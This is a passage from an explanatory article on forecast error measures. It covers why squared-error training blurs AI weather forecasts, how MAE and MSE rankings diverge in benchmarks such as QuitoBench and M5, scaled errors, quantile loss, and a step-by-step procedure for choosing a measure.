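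The loss gives every error below 2δ a larger penalty than ½e² does, although Pereira and colleagues designed it to penalize disastrous forecasts heavily and small errors lightly. Its slope also doesn't shrink as the error approaches zero. This may help the model keep improving when its errors are already small. Squared error didn't perfectly match the test either, because the full model is trained on forecasts up to three days ahead, and an error that is small at three days can grow by day ten.

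A mismatch can also help when the training data contain faults that the test data don't. Noel and colleagues tested this on four regression tasks, none of them forecasting. For house prices, concrete strength and wine quality, they scaled the values to run from 0 to 1, corrupted 20 or 30% of the training values with noise of 0.5, and kept the test values clean. For the task of locating a handwritten digit in an image, they moved 20% of the correct positions by 20 to 30 pixels. The table gives the root mean squared error on the test data, from 30 or 50 runs.

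| Training loss | House prices | Concrete strength | Wine quality | Digit position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 0.209 | 0.242 | 0.211 | 0.084 |
| Huber loss | 0.200 | 0.269 | 0.199 | 0.088 |
| Log-cosh | 0.200 | 0.218 | 0.188 | 0.085 |
| Smooth absolute error | 0.202 | 0.214 | 0.179 | 0.082 |
| Square-root loss | 0.206 | 0.214 | 0.162 | 0.071 |

In Noel and colleagues' comparison, training on squared error never gave the best result on any of the four tasks, even though the test used squared errors. Huber loss did worse than squared error on two of the tasks. They didn't train a network on absolute error itself, so their table can't show whether the smooth versions of it are an improvement.

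A stronger reason for caution is that the networks trained on squared error did much worse than always forecasting the average, even on their training data. Their R² for wine quality was −0.74, where the average scores 0, and the same happened with concrete strength. A network can easily learn to produce a constant, so something probably went wrong with the fitting, and the comparison may reflect that more than the differences between the losses.

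Limited data can justify training on one measure and evaluating on another, even when the data has no faults. In the earlier example of 25 normal values, the mean gave a slightly lower expected MAE than the median. This argument fails for skewed data, where the mean and median differ however much data there is.

Training a model on the measure used to evaluate it is a sensible default, particularly for skewed quantities, but it isn't a rule. A team can train the same model on two or three losses and compare the results on separate validation data, using the final evaluation measure. Alternatively, Birkel suggests training a model to forecast the whole distribution, then reporting its mean for MSE and its median for MAE. If the forecast distributions are accurate, the model doesn't need to be retrained for each measure.

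### Why AI weather forecasts blur

A weather model trained on the same measure used to evaluate it can still produce forecasts that users dislike. Suppose a storm will add 10 m/s to the wind at one of two places, and each is equally likely. A forecaster who picks one place has no error half the time. The rest of the time, the squared error is 10² where the storm was forecast and 10² where it struck, so the expected total is 100. Forecasting an extra 5 m/s at both places gives 5² + 5² = 50 every time. The forecast with the lower expected squared error is therefore a weak storm spread over both places, which certainly won't happen.

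Meteorologists call this the double penalty. It arises because forecasting the mean minimizes squared error. The mean here is 5 m/s at each place, but a map of means may not look like any possible weather. Absolute error does not solve the problem. The two forecasts in this example have the same expected absolute error, 10, and with three equally likely places the best forecast is no storm.

Subich and colleagues work out how much blurring is best. Suppose the real weather varies with a standard deviation of 1, the forecast varies with a standard deviation of σ, and the correlation between them is ρ. Then

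expected squared error = σ² + 1 − 2σρ

which is lowest when σ = ρ. If the correlation is 0.5, a forecast with realistic variation scores 1, no better than forecasting the long-term average every time. A forecast with half the real variation scores 0.75. Small features are harder to predict than large ones, so they fade first.

Real scores follow this pattern. In Pereira and colleagues' comparison of ten-day forecasts for 2020, the European Centre's physics-based model had an RMSE of 805 for the height of the 500 hPa pressure level (measured as geopotential, in m²/s²), while the long-term average had 823. The AI models Baguan and FuXi had 628 and 634, but they lost much of the weather's natural variation after about day five, so part of their advantage probably came from smoothing. In *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* (2026), Garg, Gergel and colleagues ran ten AI weather models from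 30 start dates and found that every design trained on squared error lost fine detail.

Subich and colleagues changed the loss to remove the reward for blurring. They treat a weather map as a sum of waves of different lengths. For each wavelength, P is the energy of the waves in the forecast, Q is the energy in the real weather, and c is the coherence, which measures how well the two sets of waves line up. Squared error is then the sum over all wavelengths of

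(√P − √Q)² + 2√(PQ) × (1 − c)

When the forecast waves don't line up perfectly with the real ones, weakening them reduces the second part of the squared error. The adjusted loss replaces √(PQ) with the larger of P and Q, so making the forecast waves weaker than the real ones no longer reduces that part. For example, if P and Q are both 1 and c is 0.5, halving the height of the forecast waves lowers squared error from 1 to 0.75 but raises the adjusted loss from 1 to 1.25.

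Subich and colleagues started from the published GraphCast model and trained it further on the adjusted loss. This took about 26 days on one GPU, whereas training a similar model from scratch takes about a year on one GPU. In five-day forecasts, the original model lost a quarter of the real energy at wavelengths of 1,250 km. They report an effective resolution of 160 km for the new version.

The improvement is large, but those two figures mark different limits. The first is the wavelength at which the original model had too little energy, and the second is the wavelength at which the new version began to have too much. The control versions are better evidence that the loss was responsible, because further training on squared or absolute error left their forecasts too smooth. The new version also removed GraphCast's tendency to make tropical cyclones too weak, but errors in the cyclones' position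 did not change.

The gain in overall accuracy was smaller. For five-day forecasts of the 500 hPa level, the CRPS of the grouped forecasts fell from 84.3 to 80.5. Further training on squared error alone lowered it to 82.1, more than half of that improvement. Rainfall forecasts got worse at short lead times. Subich and colleagues explain that rain is patchy and never negative, so splitting it into waves isn't a natural way to describe it.

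Later work confirms that sharper forecasts can have a somewhat higher RMSE. *FastNet* (Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues, 2025) used the adjusted loss in another weather model and got more realistic detail but a slightly higher RMSE. Combining that loss with a penalty for errors in the differences between neighboring points brought the RMSE close to that of the model trained on squared error.

In *Scale-aware and spatially-localised optimisation of kilometre-scale MLWP models* (2026), Chappell, Arana and colleagues tried a different remedy in an experimental model with a 1.5 km grid over the UK. They based their loss on wavelets, which are short bursts of waves tied to one place, because waves that stretch across the whole map are poor at locating an error. They compared this loss with squared error and a version of the adjusted loss, using forecasts for all of 2023.

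The wavelet version had the most realistic detail, including sharper rain. It also generally did better than the squared-error version on a score that allows for small errors in position. The squared-error version usually had a slightly lower RMSE at weather stations, especially for rain, so choosing between them on RMSE alone would have favored the blurrier model. That choice would suit a user who needs the lowest squared error at one location, but not one who needs to know how hard it might rain nearby. All three versions forecast too little of the heaviest rain.

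Blurring doesn't always determine which model ranks first. *ThousandWorlds* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict the climates of planets outside the solar system, scored models on both RMSE and the square root of Subich and colleagues' adjusted error. The adjusted scores were 9 to 14% higher, but the ranking hardly changed, because smoothing had lowered every model's RMSE by a similar amount.

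## How often the choice changes which forecaster wins

In Gneiting's simulation, a pessimist who ignored the data beat a statistician on absolute error but lost clearly on squared error. This shows that the ranking can reverse, but not how often it does in ordinary comparisons. In the large benchmarks that report both absolute and squared error, mostly the same methods do badly on both, but the order of the good methods differs much more between the two.

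### How big a lead has to be

A lead on MAE survives a switch to RMSE if it is big enough to outweigh any difference in how unevenly the two forecasters' errors are spread. Call a forecaster's RMSE divided by its MAE r. For forecasters A and B,

RMSE of A ÷ RMSE of B = (MAE of A ÷ MAE of B) × (r of A ÷ r of B)

Suppose forecaster A has a lower MAE than forecaster B, but A's errors follow a Laplace distribution, where the ratio of RMSE to MAE is 1.41, and B's follow a normal distribution, where it is 1.25. A's ratio is 13% higher, so A has the lower RMSE only if its MAE is more than 11% below B's. A forecaster with half its rival's MAE will nearly always have the lower RMSE too, but one with an MAE only 1% lower can easily have the higher RMSE.

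### Average ranks over many series

In *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, Koutsandreas, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) ran a large empirical study of the measures that researchers and businesses use most. They compared forecasting methods by average rank and found only small discrepancies between measures. These were smallest within each of three categories: percentage errors, relative errors (which compare a method with a benchmark) and scaled errors.

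This is reassuring for someone who wants one method for a whole catalogue of products. It is less reassuring for someone choosing a method for each product, because reversals on individual products can cancel out in the average ranks. Suppose a company tests methods A and B on 1,000 products. A has the lower MAE on 500 of them and B has the lower MAE on the rest, but MSE reverses the order on every product. Both methods have an average rank of 1.5 on both measures, even though switching measures changes the winner for every product.

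For simple methods, it also seems to matter little whether the training loss matches the error measure. Makridakis and Hibon (1991), in *Exponential smoothing*, fitted three exponential smoothing methods to 1,001 series with different starting values and loss functions, including asymmetric ones. Contrary to expectations, neither choice affected accuracy on later data in the great majority of cases.

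One likely reason is that the model limits how much the loss can change the forecasts. The simplest version of exponential smoothing forecasts a weighted average of past values, with less weight on older ones, and the loss mainly determines how fast the weights shrink. For the product that sells nothing on 60% of days and 30 units otherwise, the forecasts will average about 12 in the long run at any positive smoothing weight, even if the model is trained on absolute error, for which the best forecast is 0. A neural network is flexible enough for its forecasts to move towards the median, as GraphCast's did when Subich and colleagues trained it on absolute error.

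### The same leader, different runners-up

*QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of MAE and MSE rankings. It tests ten models on 1,290 series of traffic to applications on Alipay, a digital payment platform. Five are neural networks trained on Alipay data. Three are foundation models, general-purpose forecasters like Chronos, which received no further training. The other two are exponential smoothing and a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the previous season's values.

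Each of the ten models forecast all 1,290 series in 18 configurations, which combined three lengths of history, three forecast horizons and two ways of handling the five channels in each series. That makes 232,200 evaluation instances. For each series and configuration, Xue and colleagues ranked the models by MAE and again by MSE, then averaged the ranks.

| Model | Type | Place on MAE (average rank) | Place on MSE (average rank) |
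|---|---|---|---|
| CrossFormer | Trained network | 1 (2.86) | 1 (2.56) |
| Chronos-2 | Foundation model | 2 (3.36) | 5 (4.84) |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Foundation model | 3 (4.21) | 6 (5.00) |
| PatchTST | Trained network | 4 (4.35) | 2 (3.33) |
| TiRex | Foundation model | 5 (4.36) | 7 (5.45) |
| iTransformer | Trained network | 6 (4.67) | 3 (4.07) |
| TSMixer | Trained network | 7 (5.51) | 4 (4.56) |
| DLinear | Trained network | 8 (7.26) | 8 (6.58) |
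| Exponential smoothing | Simple method | 9 (9.17) | 9 (8.99) |
| Seasonal naive | Simple method | 10 (9.25) | 10 (9.63) |

The Spearman rank correlation between the two orders is 0.733, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Xue and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the measure, but only first place and the last three places stay the same. Every model in between moves by two or three places. Without the bottom three, the correlation among the other seven is only 0.21. Including a few weak methods in a benchmark can therefore make the rankings from two measures look much more similar than they are for the models anyone would consider using.

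The ten models were compared 23,220 times, once for each series and configuration. The same model was best on both MAE and MSE in 54.4% of these comparisons. The choice between the two measures probably matters less in practice than this figure suggests, because when two models nearly tie, picking one over the other changes accuracy very little.

The MAE and MSE rankings were more alike where one type of model was clearly ahead. With 96 time steps of history, the trained networks had an average MAE 25% lower than that of the foundation models, and the correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.879 in every configuration. With 576 steps, the foundation models led on MAE by 13%, and the correlation ranged from 0.685 to 0.842.

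Xue and colleagues also sorted the series into eight groups by the strength of their trend, the strength of their seasonality, and their forecastability, a measure of how regular a series is. Two groups show the range:

- **Strong trend, weak seasonality, high forecastability:** the correlation was 0.976. CrossFormer's MAE was 0.180, about half of Chronos-2's 0.349.
- **Strong trend, strong seasonality, low forecastability:** the correlation was 0.442, which with ten models could easily arise by chance. CrossFormer and Chronos-2 were almost level on MAE (0.356 and 0.353).

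In the second of these groups, the foundation models took the first three places on MAE, while trained networks took the first four on MSE. TiRex fell from first on MAE to sixth on MSE. Low forecastability doesn't always cause such disagreement, since another group with low forecastability had a correlation of 0.806.

### Why the foundation models fall under MSE

Xue and colleagues attribute the changes to MSE's greater sensitivity to large errors. That must be part of the reason, but it doesn't explain why the foundation models were the ones that ranked lower under MSE. Eight of the 45 pairs of models change order between MAE and MSE. Each of the eight consists of a foundation model and a trained network, so the order within each type stays the same.

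The trained networks and the foundation models may have been forecasting different features of the distribution. Xue and colleagues trained the five networks on MSE and chose their settings by MSE, so those networks should forecast means. The foundation models may have forecast medians, but Xue and colleagues don't say whether the forecasts from Chronos-2, TimesFM-2.5 and TiRex were means or medians. TiRex can supply medians directly, and Yang and colleagues used medians when they tested an earlier Chronos model. On skewed data, forecasting medians instead of means would lower MAE and raise MSE, which is the pattern in the table. The data are plausibly skewed because they record the highest traffic in each interval, which preserves sudden bursts. If the foundation models did forecast medians, a ranking by MAE puts the trained networks at the kind of disadvantage that Hewamalage and colleagues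 call unfair.

A second benchmark gives this explanation some weak support. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compares 25 methods on the monthly spending of 1,887 business customers of an online marketplace. It reports a scaled squared error and a scaled absolute error, and the two resulting rankings have a rank correlation of about 0.90. All four methods designed for irregular demand, which mostly estimate average demand, fall two to five places when the measure changes from squared to absolute error. Four of the six foundation models rise and none falls. However, three models built from decision trees rise by about as much as any foundation model, and the choice of target may not be the reason.

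Other evidence from QuitoBench suggests that the target isn't the whole explanation. Ordering the models by average MAE instead of average MAE rank again drops Chronos-2 from second to fifth, and puts the top eight in the same order as on MSE. Since MAE favors medians rather than means, the target can't explain this change. The foundation models must have won many comparisons narrowly and lost others by a wide margin, perhaps because they had no training on Alipay data. The same weakness could also have hurt them on MSE.

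Scoring each foundation model twice, once on its mean and once on its median, would help separate the two explanations. If the target is responsible, the means should do better than the medians on MSE and worse on MAE.

### When a few series decide the score

Large values can dominate when MSEs are averaged across series, but not when the models are ranked separately on each series. In the QuitoBench group with a strong trend, weak seasonality and low forecastability, the models' average MSEs ranged from 565 to 1,208, while every average in the other seven groups was below 15.

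That one group therefore determines the result of any pooled comparison. CrossFormer has a lower MSE than TimesFM-2.5 in the other seven groups, but a higher one in this group (587 against 565). With equal weight on each group, TimesFM-2.5 has the lower overall MSE, 73.0 against 75.4, because this group contributes about 97% of each model's total.

Even within the decisive group, CrossFormer usually did better, with an average MSE rank of 2.29 against 5.06 for TimesFM-2.5. But TimesFM-2.5 had the lower average MSE, so a minority of series with very large errors must have outweighed the rest. Xue and colleagues take CrossFormer's good ranks as a sign that it has fewer catastrophic failures, and recommend it to users who care most about the worst case. Ranks can't support that advice, because losing by a factor of 100 counts the same as losing by 1%. CrossFormer's higher average MSE in this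 group is evidence against the advice.

Pooling can also reverse a result when both comparisons use absolute error. Islam and Mohammed found that LightGBM, a tree-based model, had a lower average scaled absolute error per customer than the company's existing method (1.002 against 1.216). But LightGBM did significantly worse in a statistical test that pooled the individual absolute errors, probably because large customers dominated the pool.

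### Scaling and averaging can matter more than squaring

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Leaderboards*, tested seven foundation models and four simple methods on real series after strengthening one feature at a time, such as the trend. They used eight features and four collections of forecasting tasks. One foundation model can't forecast far enough ahead for two of the collections, so the rankings below cover the other ten methods. Their main accuracy score was a scaled absolute error. To check whether the rankings depended on this score, they also divided each model's MAE and RMSE by those of a seasonal naive forecast and took the geometric mean of the ratios across datasets.

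They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs of models ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order. Averaged over the features, τ between the scaled-error ranking and the relative MAE ranking ranged from 0.88 to 0.92 across collections, and τ between the scaled-error ranking and the relative RMSE ranking ranged from 0.87 to 0.91. With ten models, a τ of 0.9 means that about two of the 45 pairs change order. TimesFM 3.0 came first on at least five of the eight features in every collection under each of the three scores.

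These figures also benefit from easy comparisons, since 24 of the 45 pairs match a foundation model with a simple method. Comparing only the six foundation models ranked here is a harder test. On the short-horizon tasks, they form 15 pairs on each of eight features, or 120 in all. Switching from relative MAE to relative RMSE reverses only three, while switching from the scaled absolute error to relative MAE reverses 15, although both of those measures are based on absolute errors. The pattern is weaker on the medium-horizon tasks. In this benchmark, the choice of scaling and averaging affected the ranking more than the choice between squared and absolute errors.

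Squaring had a small effect here, which also fits the idea that much of the disagreement in QuitoBench arose because the models' forecasts had different targets. These six are all foundation models, so their point forecasts may well share a target.

Measuring errors for individual customers instead of the whole market can change the rankings even more. Islam and Mohammed's company forecasts each month by taking the value from the same month a year earlier and adjusting it for recent growth. Among 19 methods, this one ranked second for the total value of the market but 17th for individual customers over the same periods. Switching from a percentage-type absolute error to a scaled squared error on the market total moved it only from second to first. In a typical month, the total changes by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending changes by 32%, so a poor method is far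 less likely to fail on the total.

A ranking can also change when only the data change. In *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition*, Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues (2021) randomly split the competition's 30,490 retail sales series into halves 76 times and ranked the entrants on each half. On the official measure, a scaled squared error weighted by sales value, the average rank correlation between halves was 0.29 for the top five methods and 0.56 for the top 50. When they instead took a simple average of the scaled errors over all series, the correlations were 0.96 or higher. The official measure put much of its weight on a few totals, such as sales across all stores, so thousands of series provided less evidence than one would expect from their number.

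If one measure gives different winners on two random halves of the data, a change of winner between two measures may be just noise. Splitting the data this way is a simple check on any claim that two measures disagree.

### When to expect agreement

MAE and MSE should usually agree on the winner if the outcomes are roughly symmetric around their predictable part. If they aren't, the two measures are still more likely to agree when one forecaster is clearly better. With an exponential distribution, forecasting the mean instead of the median raises MAE by 6%, and forecasting the median instead of the mean raises RMSE by nearly 5%. If two models differ in this way, one must be better in other respects by more than those margins to win on both measures. The gaps between leading models in a modern benchmark are often smaller than that.

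Averaging over many series reduces the effect of luck, as long as a few series don't have most of the weight, but it doesn't remove a real difference between targets.

The choice of error measure is most likely to change the winner when the data are skewed or mostly zero, when the leading models are close, when some of them forecast means and others medians, or when a few large values dominate the average. Even two measures with the same target can rank forecasters differently, as happened in the Sydney temperature comparison because of one hot day.

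The agreement between MAE and MSE may not extend to MSLE, which has a different target and gives small values more weight. Neither Xue and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested whether it does.

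## Choosing a measure for a given forecasting task

Most published advice on choosing an error measure starts with features of the data, such as outliers or many zeros. These features can rule out a measure, but the data can't show which errors matter to the people who use the forecast.

### Published guidance

In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler were mainly worried about measures that can't be calculated for some data. They took the measures that others had recommended for comparing accuracy across series and tried them on three ordinary examples, including monthly returns on Disney shares and monthly sales of a lubricant. Zeros and repeated values made many of the results infinite or undefined. Only their own proposal, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), worked on all three, and they argued that scaled errors should become the standard. In *A note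 on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, Franses (2015) supports them because MASE suits the usual statistical tests of whether two forecasts are equally accurate, though this is a convenience for researchers and has little to do with what a user needs.

Hewamalage and colleagues give a checklist that rates about twenty measures against ten features of the data. These are their ratings for five kinds of measure, where RMSSE is the squared counterpart of MASE:

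| Measure | Outliers | Many zeros | Sudden change of level when the forecast starts or later |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE | Unsuitable | Suitable | Suitable |
| MAE | Suitable | Unsuitable | Suitable |
| MASE | Suitable | Unsuitable | Unsuitable |
| RMSSE | Unsuitable | Use with caution | Unsuitable |
| Log measures such as RMSLE | Suitable | Suitable | Suitable |

When series differ greatly in size, the largest can dominate a pooled MAE or RMSE. This is acceptable if the largest series are the ones that matter. Otherwise, forecasters can scale the errors, or rank the models on each series and average the ranks. Hyndman and Koehler left ranks out of their comparison because a rank does not show how large the errors are.

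The bottom row of the checklist can mislead a manager whose spare-part sales have both outliers and many zeros, because the checklist shows only the log measures as suitable for both. For the product that sells nothing on 60% of days and 30 units on the others, the best forecast under MSLE is 2.95 units a day, far below average sales of 12.

Newer guides put more weight on how the forecast will be used. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (Liu, Cabrera Martin and colleagues, 2026) bases the choice on the type of task, the structure of the data and the consequences of errors. *Foundation Model Forecasts* (2025) similarly argues that the right measure depends on the type of forecast and the operational task. This advice is better, but it is not detailed enough for a forecaster. For example, *Foundation Model Forecasts* groups MAE, MSE and MASE together as measures of "central tendency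 accuracy", without distinguishing MSE, which is minimized by forecasting the mean, from MAE and MASE, which are minimized by forecasting the median.

### Scaled errors

A scaled error divides a forecast's error by the typical error of a naive forecast on the training data. The naive forecast for each period is simply the previous period's value. If yₜ is the value in period t:

MASE = MAE of the forecasts ÷ average of |yₜ − yₜ₋₁| in the training data

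RMSSE = √[MSE of the forecasts ÷ average of (yₜ − yₜ₋₁)² in the training data]

For seasonal data, evaluators often replace yₜ₋₁ with the value one season earlier. *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which compares an AI forecaster with classical models, does this in its main measure, MASE, and also reports RMSSE.

Suppose a spare part sold 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0 and 0 units over ten weeks. The nine week-to-week changes have an average size of 20/9, or 2.22, and an average square of 100/9, or 11.11. Over the next ten weeks, the part sells 5 units in each of two weeks and none in the other eight. One forecaster predicts 0 every week, and another predicts the average, 1.

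| Forecast | MAE | MASE | MSE | RMSSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 every week | 1 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.67 |
| 1 every week | 1.6 | 0.72 | 4 | 0.60 |

If the part sold 500 units at a time and the forecasts were 0 and 100, every MASE and RMSSE would stay the same, so an evaluator can average these measures over products with different sales volumes. Scaling doesn't change which forecast scores better, so the forecast of zero still has the lower MASE.

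A MASE below 1 doesn't necessarily mean a forecast is good, though people often read it that way. The useless forecast of zero scores 0.45 here. A score above 1 isn't always a failure either, because the denominator comes from the training data, which may have been easier to forecast. In the marketplace study by Islam and Mohammed, the seasonal naive forecast that supplied the denominators had an average MASE of 1.235, so a method that scored 1.1 had a lower average error than the benchmark. Hewamalage and colleagues add that a one-step naive forecast is an easy benchmark for a model that forecasts many steps ahead. They recommend a benchmark with the same horizon, although this is harder to calculate and explain.

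The denominators also act as weights. If one product's sales usually changed by 0.5 units a week and another's by 10, an error of 5 adds 10 to the first product's score and 0.5 to the second's. If a product's sales never changed in the training data, its denominator is zero and its score is undefined.

### Why the M5 competition squared its errors

The M5 competition of 2020 asked entrants to forecast daily sales at Walmart, the US retailer, up to 28 days ahead. The previous competition had used a percentage error and a version of the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020, *The M5 Accuracy competition*). Many M5 series were mostly zeros, so absolute errors would have rewarded forecasts close to zero. The organizers wanted forecasts of average sales, so they chose the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE).

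Squared errors also suited the way forecasts were submitted. Entrants forecast 30,490 combinations of product and store, and the organizers added these up to get forecasts for departments, stores, states and the overall total. The mean of a total is the sum of the individual means, which generally isn't true of medians.

The organizers calculated each denominator only from the product's first sale onward. Otherwise, a product launched halfway through the training data would have had a denominator about half as large and an RMSSE about 41% higher for the same forecasts.

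The forecast that minimizes expected RMSSE isn't exactly the mean, because the organizers took a square root for each series before averaging. Assuming days are independent, the best constant forecast for the product that sells 30 units on 40% of days is about 11.9, close to the mean of 12. But for a product that sells one unit on 10% of days and nothing otherwise, it is about 0.077, 23% below the mean. Averaging the squared scaled errors without taking roots would remove this bias but give more weight to the series with the worst errors.

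The zeros also affected the final score less than the organizers' explanation suggests. Makridakis and colleagues weighted twelve levels of aggregation equally, and weighted the series within each level by recent dollar sales. Nine of these levels together contain only 154 series, each the total for a whole department, store or larger group. These 154 series therefore had three quarters of the weight, and the other 42,686, which contained most of the zeros, had one quarter.

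### Testing the common rules

Suppose a warehouse buys stock equal to the sum of its daily forecasts for a product. It ships 10 units on nine days out of ten and 200 units on the tenth, when a bulk order arrives at random. The bulk orders look like outliers and the data have a wide range, so the usual rules suggest MAE, Huber loss or MSLE.

| Measure | Best daily forecast | Total for 100 days |
|---|---|---|
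| MSE or RMSE | 29 | 2,900 |
| MAE | 10 | 1,000 |
| Huber loss (δ = 3) | 10.3 | 1,033 |
| MSLE | 13.7 | 1,371 |

Expected sales over the 100 days are 2,900 units, so three of the four choices leave the warehouse with less than half the stock it needs.

The rule "use MAE when there are outliers" works when the outliers are recording faults, or when each unit of error matters equally and the median is an acceptable forecast. It fails here because the bulk orders are real sales.

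Huber loss is a good choice if the harm from an error grows quickly at first and then more slowly, as the Bureau of Meteorology judged for temperature. Calling it a compromise can mislead, because the forecast it gives may be much closer to the median than to the mean. In the warehouse example, the median is 10 and the mean is 29, and a threshold of 3 gives a forecast of 10.3. A forecast halfway between the median and the mean would need a threshold of 85.5. Hewamalage and colleagues suggest designing evaluation measures similar to Huber loss as future work, but Taggart had already done much of this in 2021.

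MSLE suits quantities that grow by multiplication, such as an epidemic in its early weeks, when the evaluator wants to measure errors in the growth rate. A wide range of values alone doesn't justify using it. If the range comes from pooling large and small series, scaled errors reduce the imbalance without pulling the forecasts below the mean. If the range is within one series, errors on the large values may be the ones that cost money. Hewamalage and colleagues warn that log measures greatly reduce the impact of errors on a series with exponential growth. If a company doubles in size six times, MSLE penalizes a 20% miss at its final size about as much as a 20% miss in the first year, although the later miss is 64 times larger in absolute terms.

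RMSE is the usual recommendation when large errors do disproportionate harm, for example when one error of 10 is worse than ten errors of 1. MAE gives both cases the same total weight.

The rule fails if costs stop growing once errors reach a certain size. Suppose a delivery company refunds $1 for each minute by which its predicted arrival time is wrong, up to $30 per delivery. One forecaster is wrong by 20 minutes on all four deliveries, so the company refunds $80. Another is wrong by 10 minutes on three deliveries and by 60 on the fourth, so the company refunds $60. The first forecaster has the lower RMSE (20 against 31.2) and the lower MAE (20 against 22.5), but costs the company more.

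The last common rule is to report several measures. Hewamalage and colleagues recommend this as a sanity check, with one measure chosen as the main one, since no forecast can be optimized for all of them. Islam and Mohammed treat agreement between MASE and RMSSE as evidence and disagreement as a warning. Their results show why a main measure is still necessary. DeepAR, a neural network, had the lowest RMSSE (0.806) but ranked fourth on MASE (0.932), on which TimesFM 2.5 ranked first (0.926). The company selects its methods on RMSSE, which would favor DeepAR. But DeepAR needed more history than some customers had, so it was scored on about 10% fewer cases, and its 3% lead on RMSSE may partly reflect that.

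Reporting several measures can give false confidence if they are closely related, as MAE and MASE are on a single series. If no main measure is named in advance, a developer can also report whichever result looks best.

### When errors in one direction cost more

None of the five measures accounts for the difference in cost between a forecast that is too low and one that is too high. MSLE penalizes the two errors differently, but not according to their actual costs. *Utility-Weighted Forecasting and Calibration for Risk-Adjusted Decisions under Trading Frictions* (2026) points out that in finance the economic objective is typically asymmetric and depends on the decision that follows the forecast.

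Suppose each unit of demand above the forecast costs u, and each unit below it costs v. Raising the forecast x by a tiny amount saves u per unit if the outcome is above x and costs v per unit otherwise. It therefore pays to keep raising x until

P(Y ≤ x) = u/(u + v)

The best forecast is the quantile at that level, which we can call α. If a missing unit costs $9 and a surplus unit costs $1, α is 0.9. The matching measure is quantile loss, also called pinball loss:

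penalty = α(y − x) when the forecast is too low

penalty = (1 − α)(x − y) when the forecast is too high

With α = 0.5, this is half the absolute error. Gneiting shows that other measures consistent for a quantile have the same form, with an increasing function applied to both x and y.

Suppose weekly demand for a part follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2, and these are the costs. Forecasting 4 instead of 2 cuts the expected cost almost in half, while MAE and MSE both make it look much worse:

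| Forecast | Expected MAE | Expected MSE | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the mean and median) | 1.08 | 2 | $5.41 |
| 4 (the 90% quantile) | 2.15 | 6 | $2.75 |

A small imbalance between the costs of under-forecasting and over-forecasting matters less. For a normal distribution, costs in the ratio 3 to 2 put the best forecast a quarter of a standard deviation above the mean, while costs of 9 to 1 put it 1.28 standard deviations above.

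A quantile forecast shouldn't replace the mean in a company's plans, because the quantiles of the parts generally don't sum to the quantile of the total. If ten depots each have independent Poisson demand with a mean of 2, their 95% quantiles are 5 each and sum to 50, but the 95% quantile of their total demand is 28. The company therefore needs separate forecasts for stocking each depot and for its overall budget.

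### A procedure for choosing

The order of these steps matters, because the first two can rule out a measure that looks ideal for the data.

1. **Establish the use and the cost of errors.** Ask users whether one error of 10 is worse than ten errors of 1, whether harm stops growing at some point, and whether being too high is as bad as being too low. If the decision follows a fixed rule, replay it on past data and add up the actual costs. Hewamalage and colleagues cite work on the M5 data in which simple methods could outperform sophisticated ones once the researchers looked at inventory costs.
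2. **Name the target.** Totals, budgets and costs that grow with the square of the error call for the mean. Equal costs per unit call for the median, and unequal ones for another quantile. Harm that is quadratic up to a limit and linear beyond it calls for the Huber mean.
3. **Sort the outliers.** Correct or remove recording faults by a rule that doesn't use the forecasts. Keep real extremes and failed forecasts.
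4. **Look for zeros and negative values.** If at least half the values are zero and none are negative, MAE will reward a forecast of zero. Values of −1 or below rule out MSLE.
5. **Decide how much each series should count.** If a unit of error matters equally everywhere, pool the raw errors. If not, use scaled errors or explicit weights.
6. **Write the choice down before seeing any results.** This includes δ, the constant inside any logarithm, the benchmark for scaled errors, the weights, and whether to take roots before or after averaging.

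If the steps conflict, the target should normally take priority. An evaluator who needs the mean but has faulty records should try cleaning the records before switching to a measure that is minimized by forecasting the median.

### Hourly electricity load with costly peaks

A utility forecasting electricity demand might cover small shortfalls with cheap reserve plants and larger ones with increasingly expensive plants, and a large surplus might be similarly wasteful. In that case, the cost of an error grows faster than the error, so RMSE in megawatts is a good main measure. The peaks in demand are real, so the evaluator should keep them in the data.

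Percentage errors and MSLE would give too little weight to errors in the hours that matter, when demand peaks. Hewamalage and colleagues use peak electricity demand as an example of this weakness in percentage errors. A miss of 500 MW at a peak of 10,000 MW is a 5% error, while a miss of 300 MW on a night load of 5,000 MW is a 6% error. Squared error penalizes the peak miss 2.8 times as heavily as the night miss.

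If the same error costs more at 6 p.m. than at 3 a.m., the evaluator can weight each hour by a cost fixed in advance. Weighting by the load that actually occurred is a mistake because it changes which forecast is best, as Gneiting shows for weighted measures in general. For example, suppose the load is equally likely to be 8,000 or 10,000 MW. Under squared error, counting outcomes above 9,000 MW double raises the best forecast from 9,000 to 9,333 MW.

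The evaluator may still want to look at peaks separately. In one comparison, *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* keeps only the cases where both models forecast a record, which avoids the bias of selecting cases by outcome. A utility could examine the hours when both forecasters expected more than 9,000 MW. This leaves out peaks that either forecaster failed to predict, so the RMSE over all hours should remain the main score.

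An operator who needs the size of the daily peak should request a forecast of the peak itself. If the load will reach 10,000 MW at either 5 or 6 p.m., with equal probability, and 9,000 MW in the other hour, the mean is 9,500 MW for each hour, but the peak is certain to be 10,000 MW. If a shortfall is far more expensive than a surplus, the utility needs a forecast of a high quantile of the load, scored with quantile loss.

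### Spare parts with many zeros

A company that stocks spare parts usually needs two forecasts. For purchasing budgets it needs average demand, so the evaluator should use squared errors, divided by the squared error of a naive forecast for each part if the parts differ greatly in volume. If many parts have very infrequent demand, averaging these ratios directly is safer than averaging their square roots, as RMSSE does. For stock levels the company needs a quantile of demand over the time it takes to get a replacement, scored with quantile loss.

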